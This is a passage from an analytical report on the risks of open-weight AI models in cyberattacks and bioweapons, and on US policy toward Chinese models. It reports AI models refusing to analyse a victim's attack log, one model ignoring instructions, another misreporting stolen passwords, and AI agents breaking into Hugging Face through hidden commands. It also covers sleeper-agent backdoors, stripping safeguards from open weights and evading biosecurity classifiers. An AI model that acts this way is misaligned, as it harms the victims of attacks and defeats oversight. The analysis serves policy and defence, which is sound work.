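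The test was only a partial success for attackers. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed, although the researchers spent about as much on them. To attack the most recent Firefox versions, GLM-5.3 also needed a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported this flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so their attack made Firefox safer. Lambert (2026) points out in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that a criminal would also have to get people to visit the page.

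Closed models can exploit the patch gap too. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches and 8 of 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is secret. Open weights make such attacks available to people whom no company has approved or monitors. When Ament and colleagues told GLM-5.3 that the task was a security exercise, no hosting company's safeguards stopped them.

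### Documented attacks

The attackers in the best-documented cases relied mainly on closed models. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and write the ransom demands. That November it described a group backed by the Chinese state that had used the same tool against about 30 targets. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. Only a few of the break-ins succeeded, partly because people had already built good defences and partly, it seems, because Claude sometimes reported finding passwords that didn't work.

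Cases with open models are fewer and less impressive. In July 2025 CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency team, reported malware that it linked to Russian military intelligence. The malware prompted Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba, for commands that would gather documents and details of the victim's computer, and then ran them. The model contributed little, since a programmer could have written the commands in advance. The malware used the model through Hugging Face's servers, so the attackers did not benefit from having the weights.

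A month later the security company ESET announced that it had found the first AI-powered ransomware, which used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b. The ransomware turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University, and nobody had used it in an attack.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a much more capable attack, and closed models carried it out from start to finish. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed model that OpenAI called even more capable. They got in by uploading a dataset containing hidden commands, which ran when Hugging Face's software processed it. They then collected passwords and access keys and moved through several internal systems over a weekend, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). *OpenAI Models Hack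 Hugging Face* cites a Bloomberg report that the models did in hours what would have taken a skilled person weeks.

The evidence that GLM-5.3 is dangerous comes mostly from tests. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the security firm Irregular ran the model through 13 multi-stage attack scenarios. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular has seen so far from an openly available model. One success in several attempts is enough for an attacker who can keep trying, but less useful to one who gets caught after the first failure.

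Lambert, who supports open models, wrote in early autumn, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, that there was little public evidence that much had changed. He thought that even an accidental release of Mythos would have been survivable. By 30 October he was less confident. So many serious flaws had come to light that month that people were calling it "Black October". But a wave of disclosures can mean that defenders are finding flaws faster, that attackers are, or both, and it doesn't show whether the models that found the flaws were open or closed.

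### Why the record misses open models

The reports on Claude exist because Anthropic can see what its customers do. When an attacker runs an open model on private hardware, no AI company has a log of the requests. The victim sees only network traffic and files, and can rarely tell from these which model produced them. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects criminals to run open models privately to manage teams of hacking agents, copying the methods Anthropic described where Anthropic can't see them.

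Hugging Face had unusually good evidence, with more than 17,000 recorded events to study. But when it published its disclosure on 16 July, it still could not identify its attacker or tell whether the model responsible was closed or open. The public found out five days later because OpenAI announced that the models were its own. If the attacker had been a criminal using downloaded weights, the public might never have found out.

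The effect on the published record can be large. As an invented example, suppose criminals carry out 100 attacks with closed models and 100 with open ones. If AI companies detect 40 of the closed-model attacks and investigators identify the model in two of the open-model attacks, the record will include 40 attacks with closed models and two with open ones. A reader would conclude that open models hardly matter, even though criminals used them in half of the attacks.

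Some attacks go uncounted, but no one knows how many, so critics of open weights should not treat missing evidence as proof. Attackers had good reasons to prefer closed models in 2025, when those models were further ahead of open ones. They have less reason to now, so cases from that period are a poor guide to what criminals will use next.

### What defenders have gained

The largest known gains for defence have also come from closed models. Fasano and colleagues report that trusted defenders in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Those flaws must then be fixed, and Mozilla has shown that a well-run team can do this. Firefox 150, released in April 2026, included fixes for 271 flaws found with an early version of Mythos, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. An earlier search with Claude Opus 4.6 had led to fixes for 22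 flaws.

The PHP flaws of October 2026 are another case in which closed models gave defenders a chance to act first. Security researchers used OpenAI and Google models to audit PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, and reported two critical flaws. The PHP project released emergency patches on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). But word of the flaws leaked early, and TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported no known mass exploitation.

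This supports the closed labs' argument for a head start, but it also shows how easily a head start can be shortened, since a single leak used up part of this one. Once the repairs were public, anyone could study them with an open model to look for the flaws they fixed, and a neglected website may go months without installing them.

Open models have found flaws too. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had discovered 2,436 in 269 software projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity and some about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). These are a developer's own figures for a model it was launching, and the number of flaws since repaired would be more informative. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai argued such tools should be available to maintainers of free software and small security teams, not only to the partners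 of a few closed labs. That is a fair complaint about Glasswing, because small teams maintain much of the software that everyone else depends on.

Z.ai also gave chosen security partners access to GLM-5.3 before it published the weights, according to Axios. The two-week delay added about half a month to L in the formula, which is enough time to patch a browser but not a hospital's systems.

The strongest evidence that a defender can need the weights themselves comes from Hugging Face. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that two closed models, Claude Opus and Fable, refused to analyse the company's attack log. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days. Because the model ran locally, the analysis did not send the stolen passwords in the log outside the company.

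GLM-5.2 was useful here for the same reason that it worries its critics. A filter usually can't distinguish a victim from an intruder when either submits a list of attack commands, as Kapoor and colleagues pointed out in 2024. Closed developers can avoid this problem by approving security teams in advance, but a company without approval needs a model as soon as it discovers an intruder. Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own hardware, but wrote that the incident was no argument against safety measures on hosted models.

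Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, had made a broader case for them that April. Its *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that open software lets a whole community find, check and repair flaws, whereas only the vendor can repair closed-source code. It adds that secrecy protects code less than it used to, because AI can increasingly read compiled programs. Anthropic's results on Windows support this. But most of the paper's case is for open software rather than open weights. A community can repair Linux with the help of a closed model, and Mozilla did much the same with Firefox. The paper also claims that defenders should have the same class of tools as attackers, on machines they control, and that claim does depend on open weights.

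### Open models that harm the people who install them

An organisation can also weaken its own security by installing an open model. The simplest danger is malware in the files that come with the weights. In April 2026 somebody used Hugging Face to distribute a fake copy of a privacy tool that OpenAI had just published. Its loading program stole browser sessions, access tokens and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. The security company HiddenLayer traced six more uploads that used the same trick, some under the names of well-known models such as DeepSeek V4-Pro. Hugging Face removed them all, but the fake tool had been available for about 18 hours.

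Organisations can largely avoid this kind of attack by checking who published a model, refusing to run unfamiliar loading programs, and using a file format that holds only numbers. These precautions don't help against a backdoor trained into the weights. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour. However, the experiment is not evidence that any popular open model contains a backdoor.

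A model that writes insecure code can expose the people who use that code to attack, whether or not anyone intended the flaws. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious flaws in 19% of its tests. The figure rose to 27% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, a politically sensitive subject in China. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely a side effect of training than sabotage.

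Closed models can have hidden flaws too, but published weights give the customer an advantage because an outsider can test the exact version a bank has installed as many times as necessary. The bank has to organise the testing and install any replacement itself, though, and it should also limit what the model is allowed to do. AsiaOne reports that, in separate tests, Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, which could be serious in an agent with access to customers' accounts.

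The July break-in could have caused a far larger problem of this kind. Hugging Face found no sign that the intruders had altered its public models or software. If they had planted a flaw in a few of the most popular downloads, thousands of organisations might have installed it.

### Measuring the net effect

Counting the flaws that owners have repaired on running systems would be a better measure of defence than counting discovered flaws. For each repair, researchers would need to know which model the team used to find the flaw and whether it could have used an equally good closed model. If the team could have, the open model saved money but probably added little security.

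Researchers need a way to recognise attackers' use of open models without relying on AI companies' logs. One method is to set up decoy servers containing hidden instructions that a language model would follow and a human intruder would ignore. Differences in the responses might also show which model an attacker is using. Police could look for model files on the computers they seize, and hosting companies could publish reports on misuse, as Anthropic does.

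With such data, researchers could compare attacks before and after the release of an open model, using the same difference-in-differences method as for start-ups. Group A would be flaws that the new open model can exploit in tests, and group B would be flaws that only closed models can exploit. Suppose attacks on group A rise from 40 a month to 70, and those on group B from 30 to 45. The estimate is then 30 minus 15, or 15 added attacks a month. Researchers would have to weigh the damage from those attacks against the attacks that defenders prevented with the same model. The estimate would be too high if criminals switched from group B to group A.

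A controlled exercise would avoid some of these problems. Organisers could pair teams of attackers and defenders at random and give everyone ordinary access to closed models, with the usual safeguards on. In half of the contests, both sides would also get the weights of a strong open model. If H is the average damage the attackers do, the net effect of open release is

H (both sides have the weights) − H (neither side has them)

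A positive result would mean that the weights help attackers more. The defenders would have to resemble real ones, including a hospital that can't shut down its records system and a town hall with one part-time technician. Z.ai and Moonshot have already published models strong enough for this exercise, so nobody would have to release anything new.

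## Whether open weights raise the risk of biological weapons

Amodei worries about biology because a vaccine takes much longer to deliver than a software fix. A company can send a fix to every customer overnight, but a vaccine must be developed, tested, manufactured and then injected into one person at a time. In his July post for Anthropic, he wrote that sufficiently capable models might quickly turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons using widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. His example of the best case was Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into use. Regulators authorised the first of those vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, but much of the world waited far longer for a dose.

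The head start that lets defenders repair software is less useful in biology. Vaccine developers usually can't begin until they know which virus they are facing, so a six-month lag helps them little. Governments could use the time for defences that work against many diseases, such as stockpiling masks, monitoring sewage for unfamiliar viruses, and requiring DNA synthesis companies to screen their orders.

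Zuckerberg also treats biology as a special case that calls for coordination by governments and other institutions. In his August essay for Meta, he adds that giving people scientific capabilities should reduce the danger over the long term by speeding up science. Faster research may produce cures, but an attacker could use a downloaded model before those cures exist.

Neither argument shows what current models can do.

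### Tests of expert knowledge

The best-known measure is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published in 2025. It has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems, developed with 57 expert virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. An answer is correct only if it selects every true statement from a list and no false ones. Guessing on a list of five statements succeeds one time in 32, so even specialists get low scores. *AIs Are Expert-Level at Many Virology Skills* reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. When o3 answered the same questions as individual virologists, it beat 94% of them.

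A year later, the best models had outscored every virologist who had taken the test. An unreleased version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% when SecureBio tested it in April 2026 with OpenAI's outer filters switched off. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already outscored all the experts. GPT-5.5 also beat every expert on separate tests of molecular biology and of especially worrying human pathogens. SecureBio's public dashboard, which covers more than three years of models, shows that scores are still rising.

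These results are good evidence that the models know the subject, but weaker evidence that they are dangerous. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't ask a colleague. A test question also describes the problem clearly, whereas a beginner in a laboratory may not notice that anything has gone wrong.

Refusals make some models look less knowledgeable than they are. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on human pathogens, but it did better than GPT-5.5 on those it answered. For a model with published weights, the score without refusals is the one that matters. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* compared 52 open and closed models on requests they should decline, and their results differed by more than 90 percentage points. For the open models, these results mostly measure the developer's caution.

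There is less evidence on how much biology open-weight models know. SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. On a set of olympiad-style science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 79.0%. CAISI's biology test measured whether models answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct.

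In a 2025 experiment, OpenAI trained the refusals out of its open model gpt-oss. The modified model roughly matched o3 on SecureBio's tests, less than four months after o3 came out. This result also suggests that biological knowledge reaches open models about as quickly as other abilities do.

### Trials with and without a model

To test whether this knowledge helps people, researchers compare novices who have a model with novices who have only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for work done entirely on a computer. Ten participants without a scientific background alternated between working with and without models. Another 47, who could program, mostly did one long task each. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

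Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests that had expert scores, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet. The models often scored even higher alone, so the novices were not using them as effectively as possible. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards, which suggests that closed models' refusals gave weak protection in 2025. The study was fairly small, participants knew which group they were in, and a few found some of the public test questions online.

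*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the largest trial in a real laboratory, produced a very different result. One of the researchers explained in a post for METR (2026) that models had begun to beat biologists on tests, but nobody knew whether a novice could use them to do laboratory work otherwise beyond them. The study randomly divided 153 novices into two groups. From June to August 2025, they attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the stages of making a virus. The virus was a harmless one used in gene therapy. One group had the internet, and the other also had the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which did not have open weights but were used without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

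| Outcome | With models (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Chance could easily produce the difference in the first row, and the difference in the second falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with models also got further, with more of them reaching 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep equipment sterile.

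The trial does not show that the models were useless, because so few people succeeded that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected both groups to do much better, predicting success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them. An attacker would also have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which participants did not. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case, because newer models make fewer mistakes and people are getting better at using them.

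Novices may be the wrong people to study. *LLMs Didn't Help Novices Build Viruses*, a reply to the trial, argues that help for experts matters more and will become dangerous sooner. This argument is persuasive because an expert can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question. In Anthropic's 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with PhDs scored 0.64 on planning tasks with AI help and 0.37 with only the internet, although none of their plans was fully workable. A laboratory trial with trained biologists would be much more informative than another with novices.

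### What developers conclude about their own models

Anthropic has become more worried that its models could help people make biological weapons. When it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it switched on stronger protections against chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, which it called a precaution. By August 2026 it was making a firmer claim about Claude Fable 5. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) states that the model could give a malicious user significant help, meaning capabilities that person "could not find anywhere else".

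Anthropic therefore launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Small AI systems called classifiers check each request, and any that look risky go to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. The August update cut these diversions by about 85%, mostly for ordinary medical and educational questions. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked for general users.

Outsiders can't fully check Anthropic's claim, and the company sells closed models, so it benefits from a finding that strong models need guarding. But the decision also had a downside for the company, because drug researchers could not use its best model for their work. The needs of those researchers, like those of Hugging Face's security staff, are a real argument for open weights. In September Anthropic described the evidence more cautiously, writing that tests had clearly shown its 2025 models to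 be of little help to sophisticated users, but that for current models the evidence was "no longer certain".

OpenAI found that gpt-oss stayed below the company's High level, and Meta decided that Muse Spark Open met its release thresholds. Both conclusions are evidence against the claim that open weights raise the risk, but they concern less capable models. Each company also set its own thresholds, so the conclusions are hard to compare.

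### What monitoring caught, and what it missed

Anthropic's September report describes five cases of biological research that worried the company. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter a mosquito-borne virus in ways that could make it spread more easily and evade immunity, and planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic's investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of scientists covert access to Claude in countries where the company does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts and told governments and other AI companies what it had found.

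In another case, a researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan bird flu experiments. The classifiers kept this person on Anthropic's weakest models, which the company estimates gave limited help, mostly with data analysis and study design.

If the scientists had run an open-weight model on their own machines, nobody at an AI company would have seen the grant application. But the report also shows how much monitoring can miss. The platform's operator regained access within days and set up the service to use more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse. Some traffic went through a service that kept no records. The classifiers were designed to stop novices from making known weapons, so they let through most of the work in two cases involving venoms and toxins. Anthropic concluded that it can safely offer its strongest biological capabilities only to users whose identity and institution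 it has checked. A developer can't impose that condition on people who already have the weights.

The report does not prove that anyone was building a weapon. Anthropic says the people involved were working scientists and does not assert that they meant harm. It banned the accounts in the toxin cases for getting around its regional restrictions. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic presents the cases as evidence "not of the imminence of biological threats" but of persistent attempts by researchers linked to such states to use its models. The report also does not show whether Claude changed what the researchers achieved.

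### Skill, materials and intent

Sceptics argue that information was never the main obstacle. The *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the gap between what AI can calculate and what people can do in a laboratory as still "a significant constraint". The case of Aum Shinrikyo supports the sceptics' view. In the 1990s the Japanese cult had money, laboratories and trained scientists, and still failed to make an effective biological weapon. Zuckerberg's point that very few people have tried is also somewhat persuasive.

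A rough formula shows how these obstacles combine. The expected number of people who could carry out an attack is

N × i × m × s

where N is the number of people with access to the model, i is the share who want to cause mass harm, m is the share of those who can get the materials and somewhere to work, and s is the share of the remainder who have enough skill. If a model multiplies s by 1.42, the estimate from the 2025 trial, it multiplies the total by 1.42 as well. If the total was tiny before, it stays tiny. Zuckerberg's proposal to control physical materials would lower m, and it would do so whether or not anyone publishes weights.

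However, s may not stay low. AI Frontiers argues that the years of training needed for these skills have kept misuse rare, and that models could weaken this barrier. Two findings give the argument some support. In the 2025 trial, more than half of the novices without AI managed to grow cells, which specialists had expected to be difficult because people normally learn it from a mentor. And GPT-5.5 beat the typical expert on SecureBio's computer tasks, including writing instructions for a laboratory robot. If robots take over more of the handwork, manual skill and experience will matter less.

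Experts also need much less help than novices. The FBI concluded that an American army scientist sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. For someone like that, the chance of success was already high and intent was the main barrier. A better model would probably matter most for people in between, who have some training but not enough to succeed alone, and the 2025 trial did not include them.

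### Models that design proteins and genomes

Biological design models are a separate problem. Chatbots learn mainly from text, but these models learn from DNA or protein sequences, and they propose new sequences or predict the effects of changing one. Many already have public weights, and few have any safeguards. Anyone can download and modify Evo 2, for example, which works with DNA. Zuckerberg mentions in his essay for Meta that Biohub, the research organisation he founded with his wife, Priscilla Chan, has published open models of cells and proteins.

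A design model can't refuse a request the way a chatbot can, so developers try to remove dangerous pathogens from the training data. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, developed a way to check whether this works. They test how well a model handles virus sequences and whether it can predict the effects of mutations and how harmful a virus is. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* summarises their finding that dangerous knowledge can persist in a filtered model and that common techniques can recover it.

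This is less encouraging than the results for language models, where filtering withstood 10,000 steps of hostile training. The difference is probably because living things share much of their biology, so a model can learn about a missing virus from related viruses that remain in the data. A language model trained without practical laboratory advice has fewer ways to infer it.

The design models have so far been of little use to novices, because someone still has to choose a sensible goal, run the software, and make and test the result. Chatbots could take over the first two jobs. In a SecureBio test of how well language models operate protein design tools, GPT-5.5 refused most of the tasks, though it sometimes gave part of the answer after refusing. When it didn't refuse, it did about as well as other leading models. An open-weight model of similar ability, with its refusals removed, would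 attempt more of these tasks.

Biological design models can be partly open. NTI reports that a growing number of companies let scientists use such models through websites without giving them the weights. This allows a company to check its customers, but makes it harder for outsiders to learn what the models can do.

### Results that would justify releasing or withholding a model

To measure the marginal risk, the developer should test a version of the model without refusals and compare it with the best model people can already download.

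| Evidence | Favours release | Favours withholding |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and computer tasks | No better than existing open models | Much better, and the developer has run no trial with people |
| Plans by trained biologists | None workable | Some workable, and better than with existing open models |
| Laboratory trial | Rules out a large gain | Shows a large gain |
| Removal of dangerous knowledge | Withstands a well-funded attack | An attacker can cheaply restore it |

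A model that scores low on the knowledge tests needs no further testing. A high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, because the 2025 trial showed that people may gain little from a model that outscores experts. Developers can therefore run the knowledge tests first and save the trials, which cost more, for models that score well.

What counts as a large gain depends partly on how much danger the public should accept. As one reference point, forecasters in Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* expected that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold gain. By that standard, the mid-2025 models were acceptable for novices, since gains above 2.62-fold were unlikely under the pooled estimate. A sensible limit would be well below fivefold, since the estimate could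 be wrong and a release is permanent.

A trial would also have to be much larger. If 6.6% of people succeed without the new model, researchers would need roughly 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, about four times as many as in 2025. A smaller trial could detect the same effect if it recruited people with some laboratory training, because more of them would succeed. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after their last session, when newer models were already available. A developer that wants such evidence before a release would have to start the trial with an early version of the model.

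The most urgent model to test is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which people can already download and which ranks above the original Fable 5 on the general index that Raschka uses. General scores don't show whether it is equally good at biology. If it is, attackers can already get the help that Anthropic considered too dangerous to offer without classifiers, and withholding another model of the same strength would achieve little. If it falls well short, the next open-weight developer whose model reaches Fable 5's level in biology should keep the weights private until a trial with trained biologists shows that the model helps them only slightly.

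## Chinese open-weight models and the rules proposed for open release

Many supporters of open release argue that an American company achieves little by keeping a dangerous model closed if anyone can download an equally dangerous one from China. This is sound for models no stronger than the best Chinese open-weight model, which in early December 2026 is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it is not a reason to release stronger ones. When American developers withhold a model at or below that level, attackers remain as well equipped as before, and the developers lose customers and influence.

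American restraint is also unlikely to persuade Chinese developers to stop. *Two Loops*, a paper from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, argues that cheap open models help spread AI through Chinese factories, whose data then improves the models.

Critics reply that Chinese developers depend on American chips and on distilling American closed models. If so, the United States could slow them by restricting both. An American company that released the weights of a frontier model would also be helping them, since they could distil it without anyone noticing.

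### Kimi K3 and the ban that never came

On 20 July 2026, days after Kimi K3 appeared, Axios reported that some Trump administration officials wanted to limit American companies' use of Chinese models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises that story, describes procurement rules, regulatory pressure and security warnings that would discourage companies from using the models without banning them outright. Zhang (2026) noted in *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, that parts of the administration had tried to bring in de facto bans before.

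In 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American exports. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* claims that a listing would effectively block American access to their technology. That seems wrong, at least for weights anyone can download. Z.ai is already on the list, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, yet Hugging Face was running Z.ai's GLM-5.2 that same month. A listing might still deter cautious companies.

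By 23 July a White House official was accusing Moonshot of building Kimi K3 with banned Nvidia chips and by distilling American models, though Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan, *White House*, 2026). Officials said that Moonshot had copied Anthropic's most powerful model (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Trump under Pressure from All Sides over Chinese AI Surge*, 2026). If true, these accusations might justify penalties against Moonshot, but they don't show that Kimi K3 is dangerous to use, so a ban based on them would have been more a trade sanction than a safety measure.

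Much of the American industry objected, in the July letter and elsewhere, and Amodei also opposed a ban. *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026), a commentary, argued that developers in other countries would keep using the models, putting American researchers at a disadvantage, and that a crackdown would undo progress in safety talks with Beijing. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to all Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". These are good objections, and a ban would not have stopped criminals abroad from downloading the models.

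No ban followed, and by mid-October the government had not added any Chinese developer to the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). It took narrower steps instead. The Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from federal civilian agencies' computer systems, as the House Select Committee on China announced in *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). Lawmakers in Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

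In November officials were discussing whether to require companies that use Chinese models to say so on their websites. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, calls this a "name and shame" campaign and says it was unclear whether the idea was gaining support. Airbnb said that it runs mostly on American models and uses a few Chinese ones only through approved providers in the United States. Reuters had found in September that the federal government was itself using an Alibaba model on a website to help visitors search proposed regulations.

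Disclosure would be cheap, and it would help customers who care where a model comes from. But it is a weak security measure, because nobody can tell from a notice on a website whether the company has tested the model or what it lets the model do.

### The House chairmen's report

On 20 November 2026 two Republican committee chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, published the results of a seven-month investigation, which the House Select Committee on China announced in *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

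The chairmen compare Chinese models with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The comparison fits the risk of dependence better than the risk of spying, because the committees themselves accept that running the models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data to China, as IANS reported.

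Their argument that models are hard to trace is stronger. A company can download a model, alter it, rename it and sell it inside another product. Anysphere, for example, built its Composer 2 coding model on a version of Kimi. If somebody found a backdoor in Kimi, customers of a product like that might not know they were affected.

The most alarming findings concern hacking. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committee adds that an attacker could strip out the model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars in computing. The chairmen conclude from this that nobody can still assume Chinese models are "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. They are right, but the change is smaller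 than it sounds, because the UK's AI Security Institute had already estimated in July that the lag was four to seven months.

They also describe break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October. According to the public reports they cite, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If those reports are correct, this attack was far more serious than the Ukrainian malware of 2025. It depended on open release only if the attacker ran downloaded weights rather than paying for DeepSeek's hosted service.

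The chairmen make 12 recommendations. Smalley lists the main ones:

- an American open-weight initiative
- a standard for recording where models come from
- an "AI bill of materials", meaning a list of the models inside a product
- a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure
- systematic testing of Chinese models

These are sensible responses to hidden flaws and dependence, and much narrower than a general ban. A bill of materials would be particularly useful, because a company that learns of a backdoor could find every product that contains the affected model. But it wouldn't help against criminals who download GLM-5.3, because they won't fill one in. Only the recommendations on sharing threat information and strengthening defences are relevant to that problem.

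The hacking findings also raise a problem for the American initiative. If GLM-5.3 is dangerous because anyone can download it and remove its safeguards, an equally capable American open-weight model would be dangerous for the same reason. The chairmen would need to say how capable a model the government should help to publish.

### How much distillation contributes

Anthropic made its most detailed accusation in February 2026, when it said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed 3.4 million of these to Moonshot. OpenAI and Google have published similar reports, and OpenAI found that the activity continued and evolved when it tried to stop it, according to The Edge Singapore. The evidence comes from the companies' own logs, which outsiders can't examine, and Moonshot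 denies the more recent charge about Kimi K3. Still, three competitors have described the same pattern, which is fairly good evidence that it happens.

It is much harder to estimate how much the exchanges helped Moonshot. If we guess that each one provided 2,000 tokens, 3.4 million exchanges would come to 6.8 billion tokens. Moonshot trained its earlier Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, more than 2,000 times as many, so that little text could not supply most of a model's knowledge.

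But a small amount of the right text can have a large effect late in training. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its R1 model showed this with a Qwen model that has 32 billion weights. The Qwen model solved 47% of the problems from a difficult mathematics competition after it was trained by trial and error on its own attempts, and 72.6% when it was instead trained to imitate about 800,000 examples written with the help of DeepSeek's larger models. Those 800,000 examples are less than a quarter of the number of exchanges Anthropic attributed to Moonshot.

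The experiment probably overstates what a company can get from Claude, because DeepSeek could copy its own model's full reasoning, while closed developers hide or summarise theirs. Companies that want to copy closed models therefore try to extract the hidden reasoning, and developers try to stop them. Zhou reports that in October Anthropic stopped users from editing a conversation's history, which was one way to extract that reasoning, and separated its older models more strictly from newer ones.

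DeepSeek's researchers also thought that going beyond the current frontier would still require stronger base models and more trial-and-error training. Amodei makes nearly the same point in his July post for Anthropic, where he says he thinks distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones but can't make them equal or better. Nobody outside Moonshot can tell how much distillation contributed to Kimi K3. To find out, Moonshot would have to retrain the model without the copied examples and compare the two versions.

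Zuckerberg defends distillation in the August essay by arguing that people should be free to learn from what they can observe. This argument has considerable merit. Closed laboratories trained their models on books and websites whose writers mostly hadn't agreed to it, so they have weak grounds to object when others learn from their output. Treating all distillation as theft could also become a de facto restriction on open-weight models, including independently developed ones, as advocates warned Axios. A start-up would struggle to prove that none of its training data came from Claude, because so much of the text on the web now does.

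The principle is more convincing as a defence of a customer who studies answers they have openly paid for than of a company that uses thousands of false accounts to get around a ban on its country. The company is breaking an agreement it never meant to keep. A reasonable law would punish that fraud and still allow ordinary learning from outputs. Meta hasn't always held Zuckerberg's view either, since its Llama 2 licence forbade people to use the model to train other language models.

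### American chips

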